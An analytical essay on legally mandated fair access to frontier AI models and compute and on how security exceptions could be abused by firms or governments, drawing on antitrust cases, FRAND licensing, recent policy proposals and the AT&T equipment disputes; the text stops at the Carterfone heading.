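# Mandated fair access to frontier AI compute and models, and the problem of security exceptions

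## What an access duty is, and why its security exception causes trouble

An access duty is a legal obligation on a firm to let others, including its rivals, use something it controls. Railways, telephone companies and electricity networks have long operated under such duties, and owners of certain patents take on a similar one by promise. Some lawyers and economists want to extend the idea to frontier models, the AI models at or near the most capable level at the time, and to compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Any such duty needs a security exception, a rule that lets the firm or a government refuse or limit access on security grounds, because some of the people who ask for access could do serious damage with it.

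An access duty would require firms that control frontier models or large amounts of compute to share them on fair terms. A security exception would allow refusals when sharing is too dangerous. Without one, dangerous capabilities can reach people who would misuse them, which specialists call proliferation. But if a firm may refuse whenever it mentions security, the duty is worth very little to access seekers, the companies, researchers or countries that ask for access. It is also hard to settle who should decide when a refusal is justified. The people best placed to judge the danger usually work for the firm that would have to serve a competitor, and a government that decides instead has its own interests in foreign policy and domestic industry.

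### The freedom to refuse and the exceptions to it

In the United States and Europe, a firm may normally choose its customers, and this freedom mostly extends to monopolists. Justice Scalia set out the usual reasons in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004). Forced sharing weakens the incentive to build valuable facilities, both for the monopolist and for rivals who could build their own. It turns judges into planners who must set prices, quantities and other terms. It also makes competitors negotiate with one another, which may lead them to collude.

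American courts have made exceptions since 1912, when a group of railways controlled every rail crossing of the Mississippi at St Louis. The government wanted to break the group up, but the Supreme Court instead ordered the railways to open the crossings to competitors on fair terms (Guggenberger, 2021, *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*). Later rulings applied similar reasoning to a news agency that restricted its membership and to an electric utility that refused to supply towns that wanted to run their own retail service.

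The best-known statement of the rule that grew out of these cases is the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), a federal appeals court's ruling on a long-distance carrier's demand for connections to AT&T's local telephone network. An essential facility is an input that one firm controls and that rivals need in order to compete and cannot reasonably duplicate. To establish liability for refusing access, a plaintiff has to prove four things:

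1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

A firm that meets the test must offer the facility on non-discriminatory terms. AT&T's local network easily satisfied the second element because it had millions of miles of cable and line, and no regulator would have authorised a second network.

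Arguments about security belong under the fourth element. In 1977 another appeals court, in a dispute over a football stadium in Washington, had excused owners from sharing that would be impractical or would stop them from serving their own customers adequately. Guggenberger notes that a later Seventh Circuit decision read the fourth element as covering every legitimate business reason for a refusal.

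The MCI ruling also has something close to a security exception for regulated carriers. The Seventh Circuit would have excused AT&T's refusal if the company had a reasonable basis in regulatory policy to conclude, and in good faith did conclude, that "concrete, articulable concerns for the public interest" required it. MCI won on good faith with the help of AT&T's internal documents, which few access seekers will see without a lawsuit.

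Successful claims were never common. Robert Pitofsky, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, defended the doctrine in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine Under United States Antitrust Law*, a paper he submitted to the European Commission in support of a company seeking access. But he conceded in the paper that American courts rarely find liability under the doctrine. A plaintiff has to show more than inconvenience or some economic loss.

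*Trinko* made it even harder to win access through antitrust law. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon, the established local telephone company in New York, to share its network with rivals. A customer of one rival sued, alleging that Verizon discriminated in filling rivals' orders to drive away their customers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that breaching the statutory duty was not monopolisation under antitrust law. It placed an earlier case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), at or near the outer boundary of liability. In that case, a ski company had ended a voluntary joint arrangement with a smaller competitor and then refused to sell to it even at retail price. Verizon, by contrast, had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, and the network parts they wanted were not on sale to the public.

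The Court said it had "never recognized" an essential facilities doctrine and declined either to adopt or to reject one. It added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already compel access. Guggenberger, who wants to revive the doctrine for digital platforms, reads the ruling as a practical bar on new claims, although the Court overruled none of its precedents.

A developer that sells the public access to its model and then cuts off one competitor seems closer to the facts of *Aspen* than a developer that has never offered its model outside the company. If Congress wrote an access duty for AI, courts would probably leave its enforcement to the regulator, as they did with telephones. The duty's effect would then depend mostly on the wording of the statute's security exception.

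European law reached a similarly strict position by another route. In a 1992 harbour case, the European Commission loosely defined an essential facility as infrastructure without which competitors cannot serve their customers, according to *The "Essential Facilities" Doctrine in EC Competition Law* (1999). The leading judgment is the European Court of Justice's *Oscar Bronner* (1998). Bronner published the newspaper *Der Standard*, which had 3.6% of Austrian daily circulation. Its competitor Mediaprint, whose two papers had 46.8%, ran Austria's only nationwide newspaper home-delivery service and would not carry *Der Standard* on the terms Bronner wanted.

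For the refusal to be an abuse, it had to be likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in the daily newspaper market and lack any objective justification. Home delivery also had to be indispensable to Bronner's business, with no actual or potential substitute. It was not indispensable, because newspapers also reached readers by post and through shops and kiosks, and nothing made it impossible or unreasonably difficult for other publishers to set up a second delivery service, alone or together.

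Bronner argued that its circulation was too small to support its own home-delivery service, but the European Court of Justice found this insufficient. Bronner would have had to show that a second service was unviable even for papers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's. By the same reasoning, a start-up that cannot afford to train a frontier model would have to show that a firm of the incumbent's size could not train one either. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the court relaxed the indispensability condition for platforms that their owners built with outside users in mind. A dominant firm can raise security concerns as an objective justification for refusing access.

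Some patent owners accept an access duty by promising to license their patents. A technical standard, such as 4G or Wi-Fi, lets devices from different makers work together, and a standard-essential patent is one that anyone following the standard must use. A patented method competes with alternatives until engineers settle on a standard that requires it. Its owner could then charge extra, on top of the price of the invention, because abandoning the standard would be expensive. Standards bodies therefore ask patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

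A promise to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms does not set a price. Roughly, "fair" and "reasonable" limit the royalty and the other conditions, and "non-discriminatory" means that licensees in similar positions should get similar terms. The parties negotiate the royalty, and a court may set it if they fail to agree. Because the duty rests on a promise, an access seeker can often sue to enforce it without first proving a monopoly. Frontier developers do not have to make such a promise to sell a model, so a FRAND duty for AI would need to come from a statute, a licence condition or a contract.

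### What a firm would be sharing

"Access" to AI can mean several different things. One is having a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which a developer can hand over as a file. Whoever holds a copy can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

Compute is closer to a utility. A data-centre owner can rent out its chips, see who is paying and cut a customer off. But the owner may know little about what the customer is training, and the customer owns any model it finishes.

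Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and answers requests through a controlled service, with vetting, limits and monitoring. It can block a request or close an account. Customers can still copy some of the model's ability through distillation, which means training a new model on its outputs. The form of access affects how likely harm is and whether anyone can undo a mistaken decision.

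### Wrong refusals and wrong grants

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers. Let *p* be the probability that granting access leads to a harmful incident and *H* the size of the harm, so that *pH* is the expected harm. Let *B* be the total benefit of access to everyone: the access seeker, its customers and the firm that provides it. Society should refuse when

*pH* > *B*.

The firm does a different sum. It bears only a share *s* of any harm, through lawsuits, repairs and lost custom. If refusing keeps a rival out of its market, it gains *M*. It also gives up the fee *F*, taken here as net of the cost of serving. So the firm refuses when

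*s·pH* + *M* > *F*.

Nothing makes the two rules agree, and they can come apart in either direction.

| | Rival asks for access | Risky customer asks for access |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an incident, *p* | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Harm if it happens, *H* | $500m | $1bn |
| Expected harm, *pH* | $0.5m | $20m |
| Benefit of access, *B* | $2m | $2m |
| **Society should** | **serve** | **refuse** |
| Firm's share of harm, *s* | 0.5 | 0.02 |
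| Harm the firm expects to bear, *s·pH* | $0.25m | $0.4m |
| Gain from excluding a rival, *M* | $3m | $0 |
| Fee, *F* | $1m | $1m |
| **The firm will** | **refuse** ($3.25m > $1m) | **serve** ($0.4m < $1m) |

In the first case, the firm refuses access for commercial reasons but can cite a real risk, and society loses $1.5 million of net benefit. The firm would have granted access without the $3 million it gains from excluding the rival. In the second case, the firm has no competitive motive, but it bears only 2% of the harm, so it sells access that costs society $18 million more than it brings in.

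Rearranged, the firm's rule is to refuse access once expected harm exceeds (*F* − *M*)/*s*, whereas society's threshold is *B*, or $2 million. In the first case the firm's threshold is minus $4 million, so it would turn the rival away even if there were no danger. In the second it is $50 million, 25 times society's threshold.

No single rule corrects both errors. An access duty corrects the first but not the second, where the firm is already serving. Making the firm liable for all the harm (*s* = 1) corrects the second, since $20 million far exceeds the fee, but the firm in the first case still refuses. Full liability also creates new wrong refusals. If expected harm were $1.5 million and there were no prospect of a rival, society would want the firm to serve, but the firm would refuse because its expected liability would exceed its $1 million fee.

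A security exception to the access duty would let the firm refuse access whenever expected harm exceeds the benefit. If everyone agrees that an incident would cost $500 million, the exception applies once the probability of one exceeds 0.004. To use it, the firm in the first case has to persuade a regulator that the probability is just over 0.004 when it is really 0.001. An outsider can hardly tell these probabilities apart when the capability is new and has no history of incidents, and the firm holds most of the evidence.

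The firm gains $2.25 million if the exaggeration works. If the regulator catches one false claim in four and makes the firm provide access, the fine would have to exceed $6.75 million to make exaggerating unprofitable on average. That is more than three times the entire benefit of the access in dispute.

Letting a government decide changes the numbers but doesn't remove the problem. A government is accountable for more of the harm than a firm is, at least when its own citizens are harmed. But it can also have its own version of *M*, such as leverage in trade talks or an advantage for a domestic producer. People also tend to blame officials for an attack, but seldom for a product that nobody could build because access was refused.

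The model leaves out time, which matters a good deal for weights. A wrongly refused access seeker can sometimes apply again the next year, though a small rival may have gone out of business by then. Nobody can recall weights once the wrong person has them. This difference is a reason to be more cautious about weights than comparing *pH* with *B* would suggest, but a much weaker reason to refuse a service that the developer can switch off.

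### Three questions for a security claim

*National Security Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2026), a background note by the secretariat of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out how competition authorities should test a refusal that a firm defends on security grounds. They should establish what precise risk the conduct addresses, how the restriction materially reduces that risk, and whether the restriction is broader than necessary in scope, duration and the parties it affects.

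Each question tests for a different weakness in a firm's claim. A bare appeal to "security" fails the first, because it gives the authority no particular *p* or *H* to examine. A firm would have trouble with the second if the access seeker could get the withheld capability from an open-weight model tomorrow. Under the third, the authority considers the alternatives of vetting the customer, blocking some uses, or offering structured access when the request was for weights. The third also exposes a refusal that applies to competitors but not to equally risky customers who don't compete with the firm. The firm in the first case above would probably fail on this last point.

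The OECD secretariat accepts that tighter control over access sometimes reduces vulnerabilities, but warns that firms may also use security claims strategically to defend excluding others. It also sees concentration as a security risk, because when a few firms control compute, chips, data or energy, others come to depend on them and technology develops along fewer paths. A full estimate of the harm from granting access would have to be weighed against an estimate of the harm from that dependence.

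The three questions are hard to apply to frontier models. In the OECD version, the second question requires a firm to show that the restriction reduces the risk in a way that improves "competition-relevant outcomes". A restriction that protects a network's integrity or prevents fraud against customers can pass, because buyers get a better product. But preventing a stranger from using a model to attack a hospital mostly benefits people outside the market. The secretariat would leave claims that rest mainly on geopolitics or broad state interests to governments and specialised security bodies. Much of the worry about proliferation falls into this category, and officials can order or approve a refusal without answering the three questions unless their own law requires it.

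## The arguments for and against an access duty on frontier models and compute

The most detailed proposal for an access duty on AI concerns inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. Most companies that build products on a frontier model send requests to its developer through an application programming interface (API) and pay by usage, without ever holding a copy of the model. Often the developer also sells its own product, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool, that runs on the same model and competes with its customers' products.

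A developer in that position seldom needs to refuse anyone access. Besanson and Celani (2026) argue in *The Inference Bottleneck* that it can make a rival's product slightly worse without changing the published price. The rival gets slower answers, more failed requests, tighter limits on how much text the model can read at once, or later access to new features. Some of the rival's users then move to the developer's own product. Outsiders can hardly see any of this, and the developer can attribute the difference to capacity, safety or abuse prevention.

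### What Neutral Inference would require

Besanson and Celani call their remedy Neutral Inference. It would bind a provider only if many products depend on its service and cannot easily switch, if the service has kept a lead over close substitutes, and if the provider has expanded into products that compete with its customers'. An access seeker would not have to meet the indispensability condition that Bronner failed to meet. It would be enough that the provider's conduct materially raises rivals' costs or weakens their ability to compete. They expect little from American courts after *Trinko* and see a closer fit in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts duties on large platforms that regulators designate as gatekeepers.

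A designated provider would have to serve similar customers as well as it serves its own products. When its model chooses tools or services for a user, the provider would have to record which ones were eligible, which one the model chose and whether a commercial relationship affected the choice. It would also have to offer similar buyers the same terms, modeled on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) licensing, with a fast procedure for disputes.

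To check service quality, an auditor would compare the service that the provider's own products and outside customers receive over time, holding region, load and price tier constant. A gap of more than about 15% in response times or refusal rates that lasted over a rolling seven days would count against the provider unless it had documented objective reasons. Penalties would depend on the provider's inference revenue. The auditor would not need to see the model weights.

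Neutral Inference has no explicit security exception. Its duty of equal quality applies "after controlling for objective cost and risk drivers", which lets a provider treat a riskier customer differently. Besanson and Celani do not settle who decides that a customer is risky. Suppose a company sells a tool that searches code for security flaws. The tool's requests look much like an attacker's, so the provider's filters block many of them. If the provider exempts its own security tool from the filters, the audit will find a gap between the two tools, and the provider will defend it by citing risk criteria that it wrote itself.

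### When discrimination pays

In *The Inference Bottleneck*, an April companion paper with the same main title, Besanson (2026) works out when a provider would profit from serving rivals badly. In the model, one provider sells API access to several identical rivals and runs a competing application. An application's quality is a weighted average of the inference quality it receives and its maker's effort. Customer demand follows a standard logit formula, so an application's market share rises smoothly with its quality and falls with its price. The provider sets the access fee, the quality of service for its own application, and the quality of service for its rivals.

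At the provider's most profitable choice, the gap between the two levels of service is

gap = (1/*g*) × {*a·m·u* × [(1 − *u*) + *r*] − *f·z·e*/*q*}.

Here *a* is the weight of inference in an application's quality, *m* is the provider's margin on its own application, *u* is that application's market share and *r* is each rival's share. The access fee is *f*, the probability that a rival buys access is *z*, and *e* measures how strongly *z* responds to service quality. Rivals receive quality *q*, and *g* measures how fast the provider's costs rise with quality.

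A provider that improves its own service and worsens its rivals' gains profit on the customers it wins, but loses access fees when bad service drives rivals away. It discriminates if the gain exceeds the loss. A developer that earns most of its revenue from API fees therefore has less reason to discriminate than one that earns most of it from subscriptions to its own assistant. Access customers are also safer from discrimination if they can easily switch providers.

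Besanson adds a version with two periods. In the first, the provider treats rivals well so that they will spend money building on its service. In the second, once switching has become expensive, it lowers quality until they are only just willing to stay. Antitrust officials call this pattern "open early, closed late".

The assumption of a single provider matters most. Besanson himself says that three companies were major suppliers of model access to businesses in April 2026. A badly served customer can switch to another supplier, but Besanson's model captures this only through *e*, which does not distinguish rivals that close down from rivals that change supplier. He defends the simplification by arguing that many business customers are locked in to one provider's features, but he accepts that software that spreads requests across several AI models weakens the incentive to discriminate.

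Besanson also reports gaps for individual firms on a 0-to-1 scale of service quality: 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. He calls these figures a comparative mapping of risk and says they are not estimates from data. Several inputs are his own judgements, and nobody had systematically measured service gaps in public data.

The figures are weaker than that caveat suggests, because they do not follow from the formula. For Google the inputs are *a* = 0.80, *m* = 0.40, *g* = 1 and 20 rivals. With 20 equal rivals, *u* × [(1 − *u*) + *r*] cannot exceed about 0.26 whatever the market shares are, so the part before the minus sign is at most 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.26, or roughly 0.08. That is less than a third of the reported gap, even before subtracting lost fees. Subtracting them with Besanson's baseline values makes the gap negative, which would mean Google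 serves its rivals better than itself. Besanson says his ranking depends mainly on margins and on how far each firm extends into other products, but the formula does not include the second factor.

Under Besanson's rules, a regulator would designate a provider only if it met four conditions: heavy dependence on its service, wide expansion into competing products, high switching costs and demonstrated discrimination, such as a measured quality gap above 0.1. He concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four, but the gaps he relies on are calculated, not measured, which undermines his policy advice for particular firms.

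His estimate that discrimination costs society $66 billion a year has a similar problem. He attributes $45 billion of it to Google, but his central loss of $12 for each of five billion affected users would total $60 billion.

The remaining argument is that a provider could discriminate, which is a good reason to run the audits but not evidence that any provider does so. Besanson himself found no public sign that Anthropic favours its coding tool over outside tools built on the same API.

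### AI as a utility

Some economists and lawyers would go further and regulate AI as countries have regulated electricity and telephones. They usually argue that it is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. A developer pays the large cost of training a model once, so a second developer duplicates the expense and leaves each with fewer customers to spread it over. According to Zapata Sevilla's *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek made this argument about the most capable models in 2023, and also cited network effects and first-mover advantages. They expected more competition among models behind the frontier.

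A utility normally has to serve everyone in its territory at prices that a regulator approves. Under the same rules, a frontier developer would have to open an account for anyone who applied, and a public body would decide what a request should cost.

The market of 2026 does not look much like a natural monopoly. Besanson cites an estimate that Anthropic had 32% of business use of model APIs, up from about 12% in 2023, with OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. Each answer uses chips and electricity, so a developer's costs keep growing with its sales. This evidence is not conclusive, since several firms can lose money for years while competing to be the only survivor. But a regulator who licensed a single supplier now would create the monopoly it meant to control. Besanson rejects cost-based pricing because he expects it to reduce innovation, and he would separate developers from their applications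 only as a last resort.

A duty to serve every customer is hard to reconcile with security. A telephone company does not vet its callers, but most of the safeguards on a frontier model consist of vetting customers or blocking uses. A government could, however, supervise one utility more easily than several competing developers. The drawback is that this would mean depending on a few suppliers, which the OECD secretariat counts as a security risk in itself.

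A narrower version of the idea targets chipmakers. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed access obligations on dominant suppliers of AI infrastructure to stop them favouring some customers over others. Jackson and Hogg (2025) describe the proposal in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the OECD, but caution that the technology may change too quickly for such rules and that it is hard to determine a "fair" or "reasonable" price in an industry that spends so much on research.

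### The case for a strict standard

Zapata Sevilla (2024) accepts that access to general-purpose models could become essential to downstream firms. He assumes market power for the sake of argument and still opposes any new access regulation. He argues that authorities can already use European competition law, which treats a refusal to supply an essential input as a possible abuse. Telecommunications regulation was supposed to shrink as competition arrived, but it was still expanding after more than twenty years.

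He also points out that a statutory access duty for AI would make it easier to win competition cases against the same developers. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the European Court of Justice held that the strict conditions from *Bronner* do not apply where a separate law already obliges a firm to give access.

Zapata Sevilla's main concern is investment. He follows the legal scholar Nicolas Petit, who holds that large technology companies have monopolies in their core markets but compete hard with one another for new ones. If the winner has to share what it built, fewer companies will compete. Some answer that big technology firms have already earned enough to pay for their research. Zapata Sevilla replies that they also pay for failures, such as Windows Phone and Google Plus.

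A pricing rule could discourage training if it ignored the cost of failed runs. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run costs $1 billion and half of all runs produce a model that anyone wants. A successful model must bring in $2 billion for the developer to break even on average. If a regulator considers only the successful model and allows its cost plus 10%, fees will bring in $1.1 billion. The developer then expects $0.55 billion for every $1 billion it spends, and stops training.

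Neutral Inference partly avoids the risk to investment, since a rule of equal treatment does not fix the price. But a developer could then charge everyone a high price, including its own application, because the application's payment would stay inside the company while rivals would bear the full expense. To prevent this, a regulator has to judge whether the price itself is reasonable, which brings back the risk to investment.

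The legal scholar Inge Graef argues the opposite for digital markets. Where one firm is entrenched, she argues, nobody is about to replace it, so little future competition is at stake and the authorities should protect rivals who build on its platform. The European Commission reasoned similarly when it ordered Microsoft to supply its competitors, expecting new products from the rest of the industry to outweigh the damage to Microsoft's incentives to innovate. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the lead in frontier models is entrenched or still changes hands.

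In *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) found strong competition among AI firms, heavy investment by both newcomers and incumbents, and little evidence that firms start open and later restrict access. They advise authorities to judge particular practices case by case rather than impose broad rules in advance. Their think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, received support or input for the project from Amazon, Microsoft, and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators.

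Zapata Sevilla would relax the indispensability requirement and focus on the firm's justification, finding an abuse only where objective evidence leaves no explanation except the exclusion of competitors. He does not discuss refusals on security grounds, but under his test almost any plausible security concern would be a complete defence. The firm in the earlier example, which turns a rival away for commercial reasons but can cite a real risk, would act lawfully because the risk could also explain its refusal.

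### How concentrated the supply is

The four elements from the MCI case are control of the facility by a monopolist, no practical way to duplicate it, denial of access, and the feasibility of providing access. Whether they are met varies along the supply chain. The estimates below date from 2024 to early 2026 and come from Jackson and Hogg for compute and from Besanson for models.

| What is supplied | Main suppliers | Estimated share | Do they compete with their customers? |
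|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML | 100% | No, though ASML owns 11% of the model developer Mistral |
| Manufacture of AI chips | TSMC | about 99%, by its own account | No, it makes other companies' designs |
| Graphics processors for AI | Nvidia | over 80% | Partly: it also makes models and invests in cloud firms |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | over 60% together | Yes |
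| Business access to models through an API | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 32%, 25%, 20% | Yes |

### Frontier models and the four elements

A claim for access to a frontier model would probably fail because no developer has monopoly control. The three leading developers compete with one another, whereas the railways at St Louis jointly controlled every crossing. To succeed, an access seeker would have to persuade a court that customers locked in to one developer form a separate market.

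It is no easier to prove that a frontier model cannot viably be duplicated. The *Bronner* test is whether a firm of the incumbent's size could do it, and several firms that large have trained frontier models. A start-up may not need its own model, because it can buy access from another developer or use an open-weight model. The best open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones by months rather than years.

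That second option partly depends on who controls the distribution of open-weight models. Nvidia agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main platform where developers share them, for about $12.9 billion. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that the US Department of Justice is looking into whether the deal could lock developers into Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other chip makers. European regulators are examining the promise, although Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million is too small to trigger an ordinary EU merger review.

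An outright refusal satisfies the denial element more easily than the slow service that worries Besanson and Celani. Feasibility is the only element that an access seeker can often meet. A developer that already sells API access to thousands of customers can usually serve one more, unless it has run out of capacity or has a security reason to refuse.

Europe may be somewhat more favourable to access seekers, because a public API looks like the kind of platform to which the Android Auto judgment applies. The claimant must still prove dominance.

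### A restricted tier of cyber-capable models

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about twelve partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, and sold everyone else a less capable model. Three of the four elements look quite different in this case. For cybersecurity work, Anthropic had a capability that its public competitors lacked, outsiders could not buy or quickly build a substitute, and Anthropic explicitly denied them access. The case for access depended almost entirely on the last element, whether Anthropic could safely provide the model to more people.

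Antitrust law would still have helped few of those left out. A company selling security software might claim that Anthropic competes with it. A hospital that wanted to check its own systems could not make that claim, because it doesn't compete in that market. Besanson also estimates that an ordinary antitrust case takes five to ten years, and a capability this rare can become widely available long before then.

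Besanson extends his framework to such cases. He multiplies the capability gap between the restricted and public models by the share of paying customers without access, and treats a result above 0.2 as a warning sign. For Mythos he gets 0.24 to 0.38, using an excluded share of 0.95. That share should be above 0.999, since Mythos has about twelve partners and there are more than 300,000 business customers, but correcting it still leaves the result above 0.2.

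He then adds a fourth obligation to Neutral Inference, with a security exception. A provider that restricts a model must publish its reasons in advance, give access to every organisation with a comparable legitimate need, and publish the technical conditions for wider release, with periodic reviews. A restriction that meets these requirements is presumed lawful.

Besanson judges that Anthropic met the conditions, partly because its partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft. Their inclusion shows that Anthropic did not single out its largest rivals for exclusion, but not that the twelve organisations were the only ones with a comparable need. Nearly every bank and power company could claim such a need.

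A larger gap is that the exception doesn't test whether the restriction prevents any harm. A restriction is justified in Besanson's equations only if it stops a good part of the expected damage, but a developer could meet all three conditions when restricting a capability that attackers already have from an open-weight model. Adding the OECD secretariat's question of how a restriction materially reduces the risk would fill this gap.

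The fourth obligation may also not cover the programme that prompted it. It applies only to designated providers, and a provider can be designated only if it has expanded widely into competing products. Besanson scores this expansion from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5, and gives Anthropic 0.30 in cybersecurity.

Anthropic's arrangement has since changed. In November 2026 it released one underlying model in two versions, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is on general sale with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A dispute about access would now mostly be about who qualifies for Mythos, since anyone can already buy the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

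### Compute and the four elements

Compute is a better candidate for an access duty than models, although the strongest claims would be against companies that few access seekers deal with directly. TSMC and ASML come closest to meeting the first two elements. Google and Amazon have designed their own AI chips, which suggests that a large enough firm can do without Nvidia's designs. But the companies that design the leading AI chips depend on TSMC to make them, and TSMC needs machines that only ASML sells.

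TSMC and ASML have little reason to discriminate, because they do not compete with their customers. The big cloud companies do have a reason, but none of them controls the market alone. Nvidia has a dominant share and some reason to discriminate, because it has growing interests in the businesses it supplies. Its position also rests on CUDA, the software that most AI programmers use to run their work on its chips, because customers who switch to other chips may have to rewrite a lot of code. Competitors are gaining ground in some places. In China, Huawei had an estimated 28% of the AI chip market in 2025, against Nvidia's 54%, after government restrictions had limited Nvidia's sales there.

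Suppliers usually deny compute by making a developer wait longer for it. Chip supply has fallen short of demand for years, and Jackson and Hogg warn that suppliers may put their own projects or preferred partners first. Many of those partnerships involve investment. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. Nvidia has invested in the cloud company CoreWeave and agreed to buy its unsold capacity until 2032. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission studied deals between cloud companies and AI developers and concluded in January 2025 that the deals could affect others' access to computing resources and engineers. Such deals also help small developers get chips they could not otherwise afford, so an authority would have to assess each one.

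Providing access is less feasible for compute than for models, because a chip that goes to one customer cannot go to another. In a shortage, giving compute to an access seeker means taking it from another customer, so a supplier could use the excuse from the football stadium case.

France's competition authority said in July 2026 that its long investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). According to Bologa, the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating whether Arm, which licenses processor designs to much of the industry, is using that position to help its own data-centre chips.

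A merger review has already produced one FRAND duty on AI hardware. In 2020 China's competition authority let Nvidia buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment for data centres, on condition that it supply customers on FRAND terms and keep its products compatible with others'. The authority has since reportedly opened a case over possible breaches. Meanwhile, American export controls forbid some sales of advanced chips to China, which limits what Nvidia may supply under those conditions.

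Nvidia's Mellanox deal is now also a security issue in Washington. A US lawmaker says that Nvidia agreed to keep critical technology outside the United States to win China's approval (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval*). Whether or not the claim is true, a government can use an access duty to secure supplies for its own industry, just as it can use a security exception to cut off supplies to another country's.

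### Serving requests, allocating chips, handing over weights

Neutral Inference proposes the mildest form of access duty, a duty to serve requests through an API. This amounts to compulsory structured access, so a security exception can apply to individual customers and uses.

The hard case is a customer that builds its own models. It could train them on the developer's outputs (distillation), which would harm the developer commercially and spread the capability to a company that may have weaker safeguards. Besanson and Celani would protect makers of applications but do not say whether a competing developer is a "similarly situated" buyer. If it is, developers must sell to the customers best able to copy their models; otherwise, they can refuse their closest rivals.

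A duty to allocate compute requires a rule for rationing it, and non-discrimination alone does not provide one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a supplier has 100,000 chips and four buyers each order 60,000. If the supplier allocates chips in proportion to orders, each buyer gets 25,000. But if one buyer triples its order to 180,000, it gets 50,000 and the others get fewer than 17,000 each, so every buyer has a reason to exaggerate its order. A frontier training run also needs thousands of connected chips at once, and an even split could leave no buyer with enough. A regulator would therefore have to choose between a queue, an auction and a list of priorities.

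Bills in the US Congress have proposed giving American buyers priority, which would mix security with industrial policy. As Jackson and Hogg describe it, the proposal for access duties on chip makers has no security exception. Such an exception would have to cover both the buyer's identity and the purpose of the computing, and a chip maker usually knows much less about the purpose.

None of these proposals requires a developer to hand over weights. The closest legal idea is a compulsory licence, which forces the owner of a protected invention or work to let others use it for a fee. Zapata Sevilla mentions compulsory licences for AI models, but notes that they may be unjustifiable because alternative models exist.

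A FRAND rule would make licensing a model's weights especially dangerous. Once one company has received the weights, every similar company can demand them on the same terms, and each copy is another that someone might steal or leak. A security exception would have to be applied correctly to the first licensee, because the developer could hardly refuse later ones without showing that they were different.

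## AT&T's claim that outside devices would harm the telephone network

By the time of the MCI case, which was about connecting one telephone company to another, AT&T had already spent decades on a simpler dispute over whether customers could attach equipment that it had not supplied. AT&T warned of accidents and bad service rather than attackers, but its argument worked like a security exception because the network's owner refused connections by citing a danger that it assessed itself. Engineers, regulators and a jury later examined the claim in detail.

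Before 1956 AT&T ran all long-distance service in the United States, and local service in areas with more than 80% of the country's telephones. It also had a monopoly on the telephones and office switchboards connected to its lines. *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), a ruling by the Second Circuit federal appeals court in an equipment maker's antitrust suit, describes how AT&T kept this equipment monopoly after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired by cutting off service to customers who attached any equipment but AT&T's. State regulators and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over interstate telephone regulation in 1934, approved the policy as necessary for the network's safety. The ban was part of AT&T's tariff, the published terms that a telephone company files with its regulator.

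### A cup on the mouthpiece

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped on to a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921. AT&T told sellers and users that the tariff forbade the device, and some distributors stopped selling it. In 1948 the maker complained to the FCC.

The harm AT&T alleged was mostly muffled speech. At a hearing in 1950, AT&T argued that anyone in the country might get a call from a Hush-A-Phone user and that a bad call was itself a harm, according to the online History of Computer Communications. AT&T also said the clumsy device would leave telephones off the hook, a claim the FCC found "largely conjectural". The FCC accepted the argument about bad calls and dismissed the complaint in December 1955, four years after hearing the final arguments.

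In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the FCC's decision. When pressed tightly to the face, the cup made the speaker less clear and up to 13 decibels quieter. But this affected only the two people on the call, and the FCC had not found any injury to the wider system. AT&T conceded that a customer could get the same privacy by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. The court held that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

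The D.C. Circuit also objected that AT&T could sell its equipment until the FCC stopped it, whereas a competitor could sell nothing until the FCC gave permission. The court called this "inherently unfair", especially when the FCC took years to decide.

In 1957 the FCC told AT&T to allow the Hush-A-Phone and any other harmless device. AT&T rewrote its tariff to permit customers' devices in general, but still excluded anything with a direct electrical connection and anything that linked the telephone system to another communications system.

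### The Carterfone

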